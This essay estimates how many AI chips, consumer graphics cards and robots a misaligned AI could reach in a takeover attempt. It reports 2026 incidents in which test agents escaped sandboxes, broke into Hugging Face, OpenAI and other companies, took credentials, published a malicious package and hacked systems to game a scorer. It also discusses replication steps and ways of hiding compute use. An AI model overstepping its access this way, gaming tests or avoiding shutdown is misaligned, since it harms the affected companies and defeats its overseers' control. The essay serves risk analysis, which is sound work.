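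The share that leading developers use is likely to grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the operating stock at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, they would have around 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year, and it can't keep growing at this pace unless the economy grows much faster. But for the next year or two, the total stock would keep growing and a model that waited would get a larger share of it.

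### What limits the usable fraction

The 20 million is a very generous upper limit on what an AI could use beyond its developer's share, because much of that hardware would be hard to access and some would be poorly suited to a large model.

Large models need many linked chips partly because of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Running it takes at least 13 H100s, before counting any memory for the text being processed. The chips must exchange intermediate results for every word or part of a word the model produces, so Nvidia sells its newer chips in racks that connect 72 of them with extremely fast links.

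If the 13 chips were in 13 different buildings and a message took 50 milliseconds to get from one to the next, the model would need about two-thirds of a second for each word, or eleven minutes for a thousand words. It could work on many texts at once, so its total output wouldn't necessarily fall by much, but each copy would run slowly.

Training a new model is much harder on scattered chips. At each training step, the chips have to combine their results, which in the simplest method means exchanging an update for every parameter. Sending 1,000 gigabytes over a fast home internet connection of one gigabit per second takes more than two hours, and training a large model takes many thousands of steps. Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, which helps a lot. Even so, an AI that controlled a million chips in ten thousand places could run many copies of itself long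 before it could train a better successor, whereas an AI in one big data centre could do both.

Epoch AI warns that chips rated at the same number of H100-equivalents can differ in memory, speed of memory access and how well their software works, so one may be much more useful than another for a given job. Developers can overcome at least some of the software differences. Anthropic's engineers, for example, have already adapted their programs to three very different chip designs, from Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

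Big data centres are the best place for a large model, but people know where they are. By September 2026, Epoch AI had used satellite images and building permits to map 86 sites, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The owners and electricity companies know where the other 56% is. Because five companies own 71% of the stock, a few executives could switch off most of it in an emergency. The concentration might also help an AI, since the software that manages these companies' machines reaches the same 71%.

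Data centres are also getting bigger. Colossus 1 set the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since then. Larger sites make it possible to train larger models, but they are easier to find.

A government could order a data centre to shut down, but this would be expensive because OpenAI's products have around a billion users and many companies depend on them for their work. People would probably hesitate to order a shutdown if the evidence against the model were ambiguous, and a misaligned model would presumably try to keep it ambiguous.

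Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips people can move without leaving a clear record. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. At $25,000 each, roughly the price of an H100, $3 billion would buy 120,000 chips, although the true number is probably lower because a server costs more than its chips. The smugglers had companies, warehouses and customers, and an AI without human helpers would find this much harder.

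Hidden clusters don't have to be large to matter. In Clymer's scenario, the AI U3 has 10,000 hidden H100s, or 0.05% of the stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's double-counting of Oracle's chips was a hundred times larger, so adding up sales figures would not reveal such a cluster. A successful criminal, or an AI that made money online, could also afford to rent one. At about $2 an hour for each H100, close to what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic paid in 2024, 10,000 would cost $175 million a year.

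An AI that tried to rent existing chips would have to outbid other customers. Rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI-generated text and code is growing much faster than the supply of chips. About half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud business. Meta uses much of its computing power to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. Long-term contracts cover much of the remaining market. AI agents have sometimes used computers without permission, but large amounts of idle capacity are rare, and a customer paying for 10,000 chips would notice losing them.

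### Consumer graphics cards

Manufacturers also sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year for home computers, mainly to people who play games. Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents leaves these out. If 200 million of these cards can run AI models and each is 5% as fast as an H100, they would add up to 10 million H100-equivalents, half as much as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Both the 200 million and the 5% are guesses.

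Limited memory greatly reduces this for a large model. Even an expensive home card may have only 24 gigabytes, so the trillion-parameter model above would need at least 42 of them, in most cases connected only by the internet. With the same 50-millisecond delay, the model would take about two seconds to produce each word. Nearly all home cards are therefore useless for running the largest models at a reasonable speed, however many there are.

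A card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold a smaller model, with about 20 billion parameters at one byte each or about 40 billion at half a byte each, and still have some room for the text the model is processing. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best freely available models that fit on a consumer card were a year or less behind the best models of any size. Two of the four benchmarks used in this comparison, GPQA and MMLU, consist of multiple-choice questions. The gap could be wider for long tasks, such as running a company or breaking into a computer network, which matter more for a takeover.

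If small models stay a year behind large ones, home computers will become more useful to an AI even if nobody buys a new graphics card. But a large misaligned model couldn't copy itself onto them. It would have to find or train a smaller model that pursued the same goals, which is a version of the problem its own developers failed to solve. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the owners lend their GPUs willingly. Owners who hadn't agreed could notice a loud fan or a slow game, and most people switch their computers off at night.

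Home computers have one advantage for an AI, which is that nobody could shut them all down quickly. Five companies can turn off most of the data-centre stock, but no similarly small group controls the 200 million graphics cards in home computers. If an AI lost its data centres, small models on those computers could still write messages, move money and wait for another chance. They would help it survive and cause trouble, but they couldn't do much of the research that the more ambitious takeover scenarios require.

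### How long the chips last

Epoch AI estimates the typical life of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years, though it says the exact figure is controversial. AI Impacts estimates five to seven years. Both ranges are estimates of how long chips stay in service, not measured failure rates, and an owner may replace a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity. An AI that couldn't get new chips would have good reason to keep its old ones clean and cool, and to go on using them after a normal company would have thrown them out.

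If chips last three to six years on average and fail at a constant rate, the yearly loss rate d is between 0.17 and 0.33, and an AI would lose 15 to 28% of its chips in the first year. At first, growth in the world's stock would reduce the AI's share of chips more than these failures would. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in that year, an AI that began with a tenth of all chips would end the year with less than 4% even if none of its own failed, and with about 3% after failures.

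The constant rate probably overstates early losses, because most of these chips are new, and chips that wear out with age are less likely to fail while they are new. If every chip lasted exactly five years, two-thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 would still work at the end of 2029. Rapid growth leaves the holder of old chips behind, but it also keeps the stock new enough to last for several years if production stopped.

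Even rare failures are a problem for a large training run, in which thousands of chips work on the same calculation. If the average chip lasted five years, a cluster of 100,000 would lose one about every 26 minutes. Engineers save the model's progress regularly and keep spare machines and technicians nearby to replace broken parts. An AI without technicians could abandon the broken machines and continue with fewer, though one failed switch or cooling pump can stop many working chips. Failures disrupt separate copies of a model much less, because each copy needs only a small group of chips and the others keep running when one group fails.

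## Computers that AI agents have used without permission

In 2026, some AI agents (models that can use tools to act over many steps) started unrequested programs on computers at several organisations. They weren't attempting a takeover, but the cases give some idea of how much hardware agents have reached, how long they kept it and why they lost it.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could exploit security flaws. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack,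 according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own commands on 41 workers, which are programs that process the datasets users upload. Several workers can share a server, so the 41 may have run on fewer machines. The agents also had full control of at least one server and administrator-level access to one cluster, a group of servers that works as a single system. They gained this access less than 13 hours after reaching the first worker.

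They kept this access for about two days. For about four days they also used a small environment rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, mainly because it gave them easier access to the internet. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected servers and revoked the stolen credentials. It also contacted Modal, which ended access to the rented environment.

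The attack had already mostly died down by then. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time. All eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators were gone by early that morning. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents probably killed them. The agents did all their thinking on computers that OpenAI had assigned to them. The 41 workers could only carry out commands, so activity at Hugging Face declined when the agents at OpenAI stopped.

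Agents also took control of computers inside OpenAI. From 26 June they had administrator access to a server that supplied software packages for tests. A security tool flagged unusual activity the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The agents kept their access for nine days, then overloaded the server, and staff investigating the outage took it offline. On 19 July, agents in another test gained administrator control of a research cluster, started their own programs there and set up new network services on OpenAI's cloud account. OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the first alert.

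The agents did all this to get a good score. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for the answers to the test. Neither account gives computing power as their goal. However, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists shared infrastructure and credentials among the agents' other reasons for joining. METR also describes an agent that noticed it had cloud computing credentials and that no other agent had asked it to hold back.

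OpenAI gave each agent a limited budget of computing time. One agent that was running short passed its notes to another that had more left, and some that had almost used up their budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own scores. An AI trying to keep itself running would presumably have looked for more computing time instead.

### Anthropic's three cases

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

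In four of the runs, Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued even after identifying the company as real. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it identified the company as real.

In the remaining run, Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public software registry. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

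Fifteen systems an hour would be 360 a day, but that is probably a poor estimate of what a longer stay would have achieved. Many of the 15 may have been automatic scanners, which check new packages soon after they appear. Running code once on a scanner also gives an AI much less than lasting control of the scanner would.

Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish the package, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried several ways of getting money for a number and failed, then found an email provider that didn't require one. It was working on a security exercise and had no plan to rent computers, but a model that couldn't pay for a phone number would have had trouble renting a server with eight H100s, which costs about $380 a day at $2 an hour per chip.

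The earliest of these cases dates from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

| Where | What the agents controlled | For how long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | Administrator access to one service | About nine days | An overload, after which staff took it offline |
| Modal customer's environment | One small rented environment | About four days | Hugging Face contacted Modal |
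| Hugging Face | 41 workers, at least one full server, one cluster | About two days | Most agents stopped, then Hugging Face shut out the rest |
| OpenAI's research cluster | Administrator control of one cluster | Hours | OpenAI stopped the test and rebuilt the cluster |
| Mythos 5's package | Code that ran on 15 systems | Online for about an hour | PyPI removed it automatically |
| Anthropic's research model | One company's application | Part of one test run | The model stopped by itself |

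### What it would take to run the model

Neither company reports that a model ran itself on any of these machines. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out of the test environment. OpenAI's report does not mention GPUs at Hugging Face or any copying of a model's weights, the file of parameters an AI would need to run elsewhere. One file the agents took from Hugging Face was 731 megabytes, while the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would be about 1,400 times as large.

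Hugging Face had hardware that could run a large model. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, safety filters blocked the logs, so they ran an openly available model, GLM-5.2, on the company's own computers. It is unclear whether the attacking agents could have reached this hardware.

An agent can do a lot without moving its weights, because its tools can run on a cheap machine while the model runs on its developer's computers. Using a hundred ordinary servers would give the agent more places to act from and make it harder to block, but it would still stop working if the developer switched the model off. Switching a model off can take time. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. By 23 July it had shut down almost everything involving that family of models, and on 29 July it shut down one more version that its staff had missed because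 hardly anyone used it.

To run independently, a model needs enough chips to hold its parameters in memory. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-parameter model fits on two. A model with ten trillion parameters that uses a quarter of them for each token (a word or part of a word) would need at least 16 servers at one byte per parameter, and 20 would leave some room for the text it is processing.

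The connections between these 20 servers don't have to be very fast. Each token takes about 5 trillion calculations, or 250 billion per server, and each server passes about 32 kilobytes to the next for each token. A connection of one gigabyte per second, which is ordinary in a data centre, could carry about 30,000 tokens a second, or perhaps 15,000 in practice. At 15,000, each server would make 3.75 × 10^15 calculations a second, a little under a quarter of its top speed. Most of the servers' capacity would go unused, but they could still run 300 copies of the model, each writing 50 tokens a second.

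On these assumptions, an AI could run no copies of itself on 15 servers but several hundred on 20. Renting the 160 chips in those 20 servers would cost about $7,700 a day.

### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the abilities a model would need to copy itself to other computers. Models' success rate in these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute cautions that success in a test doesn't mean a model could replicate itself under real-world conditions.

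One reason for caution is that replication takes four steps in a row. The AI has to get its weights out, obtain hardware, start running there and then avoid being shut down. If each step worked 60% of the time, all four would work about 13% of the time. At 5% each, the chance of completing all four would be one in 160,000, so progress on individual steps matters a lot even if the whole attempt still usually fails.

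A 13% chance is also less reassuring if many agents try. If their attempts were independent, 34 agents would have a 99% chance of at least one success, and about 700 took part in the Hugging Face attack. But copies of the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, so their attempts aren't independent, which lowers the chance. Agents can also do better by sharing what they learn. At Hugging Face, one agent found the credentials and others used them to get further.

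In the 2026 incidents, agents used some of these abilities outside the laboratory. They got into the systems of companies with working security teams, in one case within days of reaching the internet. They didn't try to get their weights out or run on new hardware, so the incidents don't show how well they would have done at either.

### How many chips could rogue AIs gather?

In a forum debate about rogue AIs, meaning AIs that run outside their developers' control, one participant argued that rogue AIs of roughly human ability could get some chips and would be hard to eliminate completely, but that people could keep them from getting most of the supply. The participant said these AIs might never get 5% of all GPUs, or enough to compete with a large company.

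The first half depends on how many chips are already scattered around the world, many in places that no government tracks. Sellers and rental companies often ask few questions. The week before, another participant had rented three servers with eight H100s each without an identity check. Those 24 chips could hold the trillion-parameter model above but not the larger one. If America and its allies started confiscating chips, other countries might keep looser rules. The AIs could also split into dozens or hundreds of separate groups, so that finding one wouldn't lead investigators to the others. Insurgents and criminal hackers have often survived this way.

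The argument also relies on small sites, such as office buildings, being hard to find because they need little power. How much power they need depends on the model. At 1.45 kilowatts per chip, two servers draw about 23 kilowatts, which a small office could plausibly hide. The 20 servers for the larger model draw about 230 kilowatts, as much as nearly 200 American homes, and the building's owner and electricity company would probably ask about it.

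Five percent of the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was a million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $17.5 billion a year to rent. The stock is growing so fast that rogue AIs would have needed about 2.6 million a year later to keep that share. They would also have to compete for that money with companies that sell the work of similar or better models. If customers can hire a legal copy for little more than the cost of running it, a rogue copy would make hardly any profit to spend on more chips. Rogue AIs might earn more through crime, but that would attract investigators.

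Sceptics in the debate thought it would be fairly easy to stop AIs from paying for computers. Others replied that this would mean policing the rental of single eight-chip servers, which many ordinary customers use. The sceptics also thought that rogue AIs would be easier to find the more work they did. The overloaded package server at OpenAI is a small example of this.

The participants also disagreed about what would happen if governments deliberately slowed AI development. Legal developers would stop pulling ahead, so a small population of rogue AIs would matter more. One participant guessed that capable rogue AIs would make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work. Another expected that if governments could agree on a slowdown, they could also agree to cut off rogue AIs.

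The events of 2026 support parts of this argument. Two organisations didn't notice intrusions until Anthropic told them, and OpenAI failed to notice one version of its model for nine days, so a rogue AI with a few servers might well last for months. Agents also found it easier to get into computers than to get money, which matters because the argument assumes that rogue AIs buy or rent their chips. The 5% limit remains untested. The agents aren't known to have controlled any AI chips outside their developers' systems, but they weren't looking for them.

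The incidents also point to using someone else's cloud account, a route that the argument hardly considers. Agents obtained cloud credentials at both Hugging Face and OpenAI, and at OpenAI they used them to set up new services. The account's owner would eventually see the bill, and $7,700 a day for 160 chips would be hard for a small company to miss. At the same price, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents would cost about $84 million a day, so 160 more chips would add less than 0.01%. An AI that wanted to use chips unnoticed might therefore do better to stay with its developer than to escape.

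## Industrial robots and humanoids

An AI would need people or robots for physical work such as lifting, welding and repairs, and most of the robots that can handle heavy objects are in factories. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) that factories had 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and had installed more than 600,000 during the year. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian news report on the same data, gives more exact figures of about 5.08 million and 603,000.

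The stock of industrial robots equals 8.4 years of production, against 13 to 18 months for AI chips. Suppose someone had seized every industrial robot on 1 January 2026, and everyone else had to rebuild from zero. IFR expects factories to install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If installations kept growing at that pace, everyone else would have more robots than the seized stock by about May 2032. In the same scenario for AI chips, catching up took eight months.

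The 5 million is partly an assumption, because nobody counts the robots that are still in use. Müller (2025) explains in *World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* that IFR adds up the installations of the past 12 years and treats every older robot as scrapped, except in Japan, where the robot association calculates its own figure. The stock was 4,663,773 at the end of 2024 (IFR, 2025). Adding the 603,000 new robots gives about 5.27 million, so roughly 187,000, or 4% of the stock, must have left the count during 2025. Under the 12-year rule, those are the robots that factories installed in about 2013, whether or not they still work.

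A study of robot manufacturers in 2000 suggested that the real average life might be closer to 15 years. Counting three more years of installations, at about 187,000 robots a year, would bring the stock to 5.6 million. But Müller expects the cheap robots that have become popular recently to last less than five years, which would make the true stock smaller. Either way, most of the robots are fairly new, since those installed from 2021 to 2025 make up more than half the stock. Installations passed 500,000 in each year from 2021 to 2024, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026).

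China had 43.5% of the world's industrial robots at the end of 2024 and installed another 354,000 in 2025. The United States had 8.4%, or about 390,000, so an AI that could reach only American factories would have only slightly more robots than China installed in 2025.

### Service robots and humanoids

Businesses also buy robots for work outside manufacturing. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts sales of these professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025. About 117,500 of them move goods, and many of the rest guide visitors or clean floors. The figures come from 238 suppliers and IFR doesn't scale them up to the whole industry, so the real total is probably higher. IFR doesn't count how many robots are still running, but sales in 2024 and 2025 totaled about 450,000.

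Most service robots are poor at handling objects. Müller notes that wheeled warehouse robots usually have no arm. When a company mounts an arm on one, the IFR counts the arm as an industrial robot and the base as a service robot, so some machines appear in both sets of figures.

Humanoids are the closest thing on sale to a general-purpose robot, and estimates of their number vary a lot. IFR counted about 7,000 sold in 2025, while Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000. IFR's number is lower partly because it covers only robots taller than 140 centimetres and leaves out consumer and military models. Many of the 7,000 weren't doing productive work, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Research institutions bought some, and companies used others to collect AI training data. Carmakers were running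 trials with a handful of humanoids per company, or sometimes a few dozen.

There are at least four counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports the lowest, by the research firm Smart Analytics Global. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* reports Counterpoint Research's count, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports IDC's. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports a Chinese industry alliance's claim.

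| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | 3.7-fold |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | almost fourfold |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 5.3-fold |
| Chinese industry alliance, Chinese makers only | over 30,000 | not given |

If output had quadrupled every year up to 2025, manufacturers would have made about 21,000 humanoids by the end of that year. Adding the counts in the table gives 40,000 to 51,000 by the middle of 2026, which is about a year of production at the latest pace. Four-legged robots probably outnumber humanoids. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 81,000 of them in 2025, and at their growth rate about 140,000 would have existed by the end of the year. Companies use these robots for inspection and security, and most of the robots have no hands.

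An AI with money could buy humanoids instead of stealing them. Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış* reports that the whole market was worth a little over $740 million in the first half of 2026, or $29,600 per robot. At $2 an hour per H100, that total is less than nine days' rent for the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Buying all the robots would attract attention, though, because two Chinese companies, Agibot and Unitree, sold more than half of them.

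### What a factory robot can do elsewhere

IFR's definition of an industrial robot explains why 5 million of them aren't equivalent to 5 million workers. The robot must be able to move along at least three axes and follow a program written for a specific task. It must be *reprogrammable*, meaning that someone can change its movements without altering the machine. It must also be *multipurpose*, but only in the sense that someone can adapt it to a different job by physically altering it. The definition doesn't include the tool at the end of the arm.

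New software could make an arm that welds car doors follow a different path, but someone would have to replace its welding gun with a gripper before it could pick up boxes. The gripper would have to suit the boxes, since most grippers are made for one shape of object. The arm would still reach only a few metres, because it is bolted to the floor inside a fenced area called a cell. Engineers design the cell so that each door arrives in exactly the same position, and many arms would go through the same welding motions even if a door were missing.

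People also keep these cells supplied, a point on which Cotra and Lee agree in their debate. Lee says a simple robot can often do 90% of a task if a person sets the box of parts next to it. Cotra mentions that even in almost fully automated factories, someone picks things up and puts them down. Without that person, an arm would stop when its parts ran out, perhaps within the hour.

Many factories keep the computers that control their machines separate from the internet, so an intruder who got into the company's email still couldn't move a robot. That separation is weakening. ProcessOnline's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* lists as one trend the connection of office computing with the systems that control machines, so that factories can exchange data in real time. This makes the robots more versatile for their owners and probably makes more of them reachable from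 outside.

Any estimate of the fraction of these robots that an AI could use rests on guesses. If 30% of industrial robots are on a network that someone outside the factory could reach, and an AI gains control of a third of those, then the share it controls, c, is 10%, or about 508,000 robots. The share that suits the job, f, depends heavily on human help. Perhaps half the robots could do some other factory job if people changed the tools and brought the parts, but without people perhaps one in 200 could do varied work, mainly arms on mobile bases and cells that change their own tools.

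| Job | c | f | Usable robots | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other factory work, with people to refit and supply the robots | 10% | 50% | about 250,000 | 5 months of installations |
| Varied work without people | 10% | 0.5% | about 2,500 | 1.5 days of installations |

Better hacking would hardly help with varied work, because only about 25,000 of the world's industrial robots can do it. For other factory work, control matters more, but so does the labour needed to refit and reprogram the robots. If a technician needs a week per robot, 5,000 technicians would need about a year for 250,000 robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that building a new robot factory in China would take six to nine months, so refitting existing robots would save time only if an AI had many more than 5,000 technicians.

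A seized factory is more useful if the AI keeps making the same products there. Carmakers and electronics companies installed 47% of new industrial robots in 2024, and their plants already have the tools, parts and staff to make cars and electronics. An AI that wanted cars could use the robots where they stand. To make something else there, it would have to convert the whole plant.

### Brains or bodies

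Better software would make a robot more useful only if its body could already do the work. Cotra and Lee disagree about how often that is true of humanoids. Cotra thinks software is the main reason humanoids aren't very useful yet, as it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, a sufficiently good AI could put tens of thousands of existing humanoids to work as soon as it could control them.

Lee thinks robot bodies are far from good enough. The human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics, while picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, mentions roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack sensors that could record what a hand feels, so robots have little data from which to learn touch. Others reply that self-driving cars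 make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes by adding lidar (which measures distances with lasers) and radar, and that pressure sensors combined with infrared might similarly be enough for hands.

Lee's other objection concerns energy use, reliability and repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He gives the example of Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches on pavements. Six years earlier he had written that they seemed about to spread everywhere, because the hardware worked and people found them useful. The company has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects a combination of reliability problems, maintenance and low profits.

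That example is weaker evidence about takeover than about business, because an AI that had already seized some robots wouldn't care whether they made a profit. It would still have to repair them, however, and humanoids are far more complex than Starship's robots.

Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be self-sufficient within ten years, although part of her estimate comes from the possibility that a superintelligence invents something quite different from today's robots. Lee puts the chance of this at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median is 50 years.

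If a person can do a job by controlling a robot's arms, the arms aren't what prevents the robot from doing it alone. For *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023), Zhao, Kumar and colleagues built a pair of arms with simple two-fingered grippers for less than $20,000. An operator moves two smaller arms by hand, and the larger pair copies the movements. Operators could thread cable ties this way. A program trained on about ten minutes of recordings per task could then slot a battery into place or open a small plastic cup in 80 to 90% of attempts.

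The experiment supports Cotra's side of the argument about hands, because the arms had no sense of touch. Denain and Rivière make a similar point about the company Physical Intelligence, which has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. But the arms stood at a table with mains power and researchers next to them, so the experiment doesn't test whether a walking robot could do the same work for months without breaking.

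Language models have also directed ordinary robots that anyone can buy. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in practical jobs, had several models steer a robot vacuum cleaner to find some butter and deliver it to someone. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95%, so the difference came from whoever was steering. Newer models may well do better. A vacuum cleaner has no hands, so the result has little bearing on Lee's main worry.

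Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much a model helps people who have never worked with robots. Eight employees tried to program a robot dog to fetch a ball, four with Claude and four without. The group with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other group finished six. On the tasks both groups finished, the group with Claude took about half as long. The sample was very small, but an AI that wanted to use thousands of robots from different manufacturers would need to learn each one's software, and in this test a 2025 model already made that work faster.

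The market also provides some evidence for Lee's view. IFR reports that humanoids often need remote operators. If good control were all that was missing, companies could hire operators in low-wage countries and send thousands of humanoids into warehouses. A $29,600 robot that lasted three years would cost about $10,000 a year before repairs. Companies have not done this on a large scale, which IFR attributes to high training and maintenance costs, safety standards and the lack of a strong business case. Remote control is slow and awkward, though, so a skilled AI inside the robot might do better than a remote operator.

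Cotra and Lee largely agree on what would settle the question. Cotra would like to see graphs of how quickly robotic hands improve and how many humanoids manufacturers make. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he is wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. Shipments roughly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, and Smart Analytics Global estimates that industrial and commercial buyers took more than 70% of them, up from about 50% a year earlier. But Chinese customers bought most of the 25,000 humanoids in IDC's figure, in large part because the Chinese government has set up "robot schools" to train AI for physical work, and the robots in these schools aren't yet replacing workers.

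Even if Cotra is right, there are too few existing humanoids to make much difference. If the stock is 45,000 and an AI could control half of them, it would have 22,500. Half is a much larger share than for factory arms, because a few companies make most humanoids and update their software.

| Case | Share fit for varied work | Usable humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Today's software | 10% | about 2,300 |
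| Much better software, but bodies are the main limit | 20% | 4,500 |
| Much better software, and bodies are good enough | 80% | 18,000 |

All the percentages are guesses. In the most favourable case, 18,000 humanoids working 12 hours a day and charging for the other 12 would do the work of about 38,000 people working 40 hours a week. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are currently needed to sustain the world's AI systems. If the robots broke down as quickly as Lee's hypothetical robot with the bad elbow motor, fewer than 250 of the 18,000 would still be working after a month without repairs.

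Lee himself suggests that people could compensate for humanoids' poor hands by redesigning the world's machines with bigger knobs. If the robots were also cheap and reliable, they could then do most jobs. That is plausible for a society with years to rebuild its equipment. But an AI that used existing robots to avoid waiting for new ones would first have to rebuild a great many other machines.

### How quickly manufacturers could make more

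In a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière examine what would happen to production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They look at five kinds of robot and assume that demand jumps at the end of 2027, when money stops being a constraint.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly output clearly achievable by end of 2030 | More ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million |
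| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years | no estimate | no estimate |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | no estimate | no estimate |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million |

These ranges come from two methods. The first uses earlier cases in which demand for a complicated product rose suddenly. American output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year once the country mobilised, so growth sped up by a factor of about 2.2. For Soviet tanks the factor was about 1.4. A ten-month doubling time for four-legged robots is equivalent to 2.3-fold growth a year. Multiplying this by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2-fold to 5-fold growth, or a doubling about every five to seven months. The same method gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year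 by the end of 2030.

Another estimate comes from the part that would run out first, the *reducer*, which is a set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little force, and the reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones, along with others for the smaller joints. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids if every other buyer goes without. Cameras, batteries and bearings are far less scarce.

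Denain and Rivière trust the estimate based on parts more than the one based on history, so they consider 10 million humanoids a year ambitious rather than average. Reducers require far less precision than chips, and Chinese companies are already expanding quickly. But more dexterous robots would worsen the reducer shortage. Tesla's current humanoid design has about 50 actuators (motors and other moving parts) in each hand, and if other manufacturers copied it, each robot could need three times as many reducers as the study assumes.

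Factory arms have reducers in their joints, so the existing stock of 5 million is also a source of spare parts. If a tenth of the arms each supplied three usable cycloidal reducers, there would be enough of them for about 380,000 humanoids. Humanoids also need planetary reducers, which salvage wouldn't supply. The gears from an arm that lifts car doors are mostly too big for a walking robot, and someone would have to take the arms apart.

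So far, humanoid production is roughly following the trend in the study. Doubling every six months from 16,000 would give 64,000 in 2026. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000, Smart Analytics Global about 60,000 and Bank of America about 90,000. Denain and Rivière don't expect the trend to last, because the numbers are still tiny and most buyers so far want robots for research or publicity. They assume that growth slows and manufacturers are making about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Forecasts for 2030 that don't assume a sudden jump in demand go from half a million (Smart Analytics Global) to 1.2 million (Bank of America), which is below Denain and Rivière's range.

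On those assumptions, very roughly 200,000 humanoids would exist when demand jumped at the end of 2027. New factories would take at least six to nine months to open, and existing production lines would add another 130,000 to 220,000 in that time. An AI that took over every humanoid would therefore have about 300,000 to 400,000 by the time new factories opened. That is far more than exist today, but few compared with the tens of millions of people in Cotra's guess.

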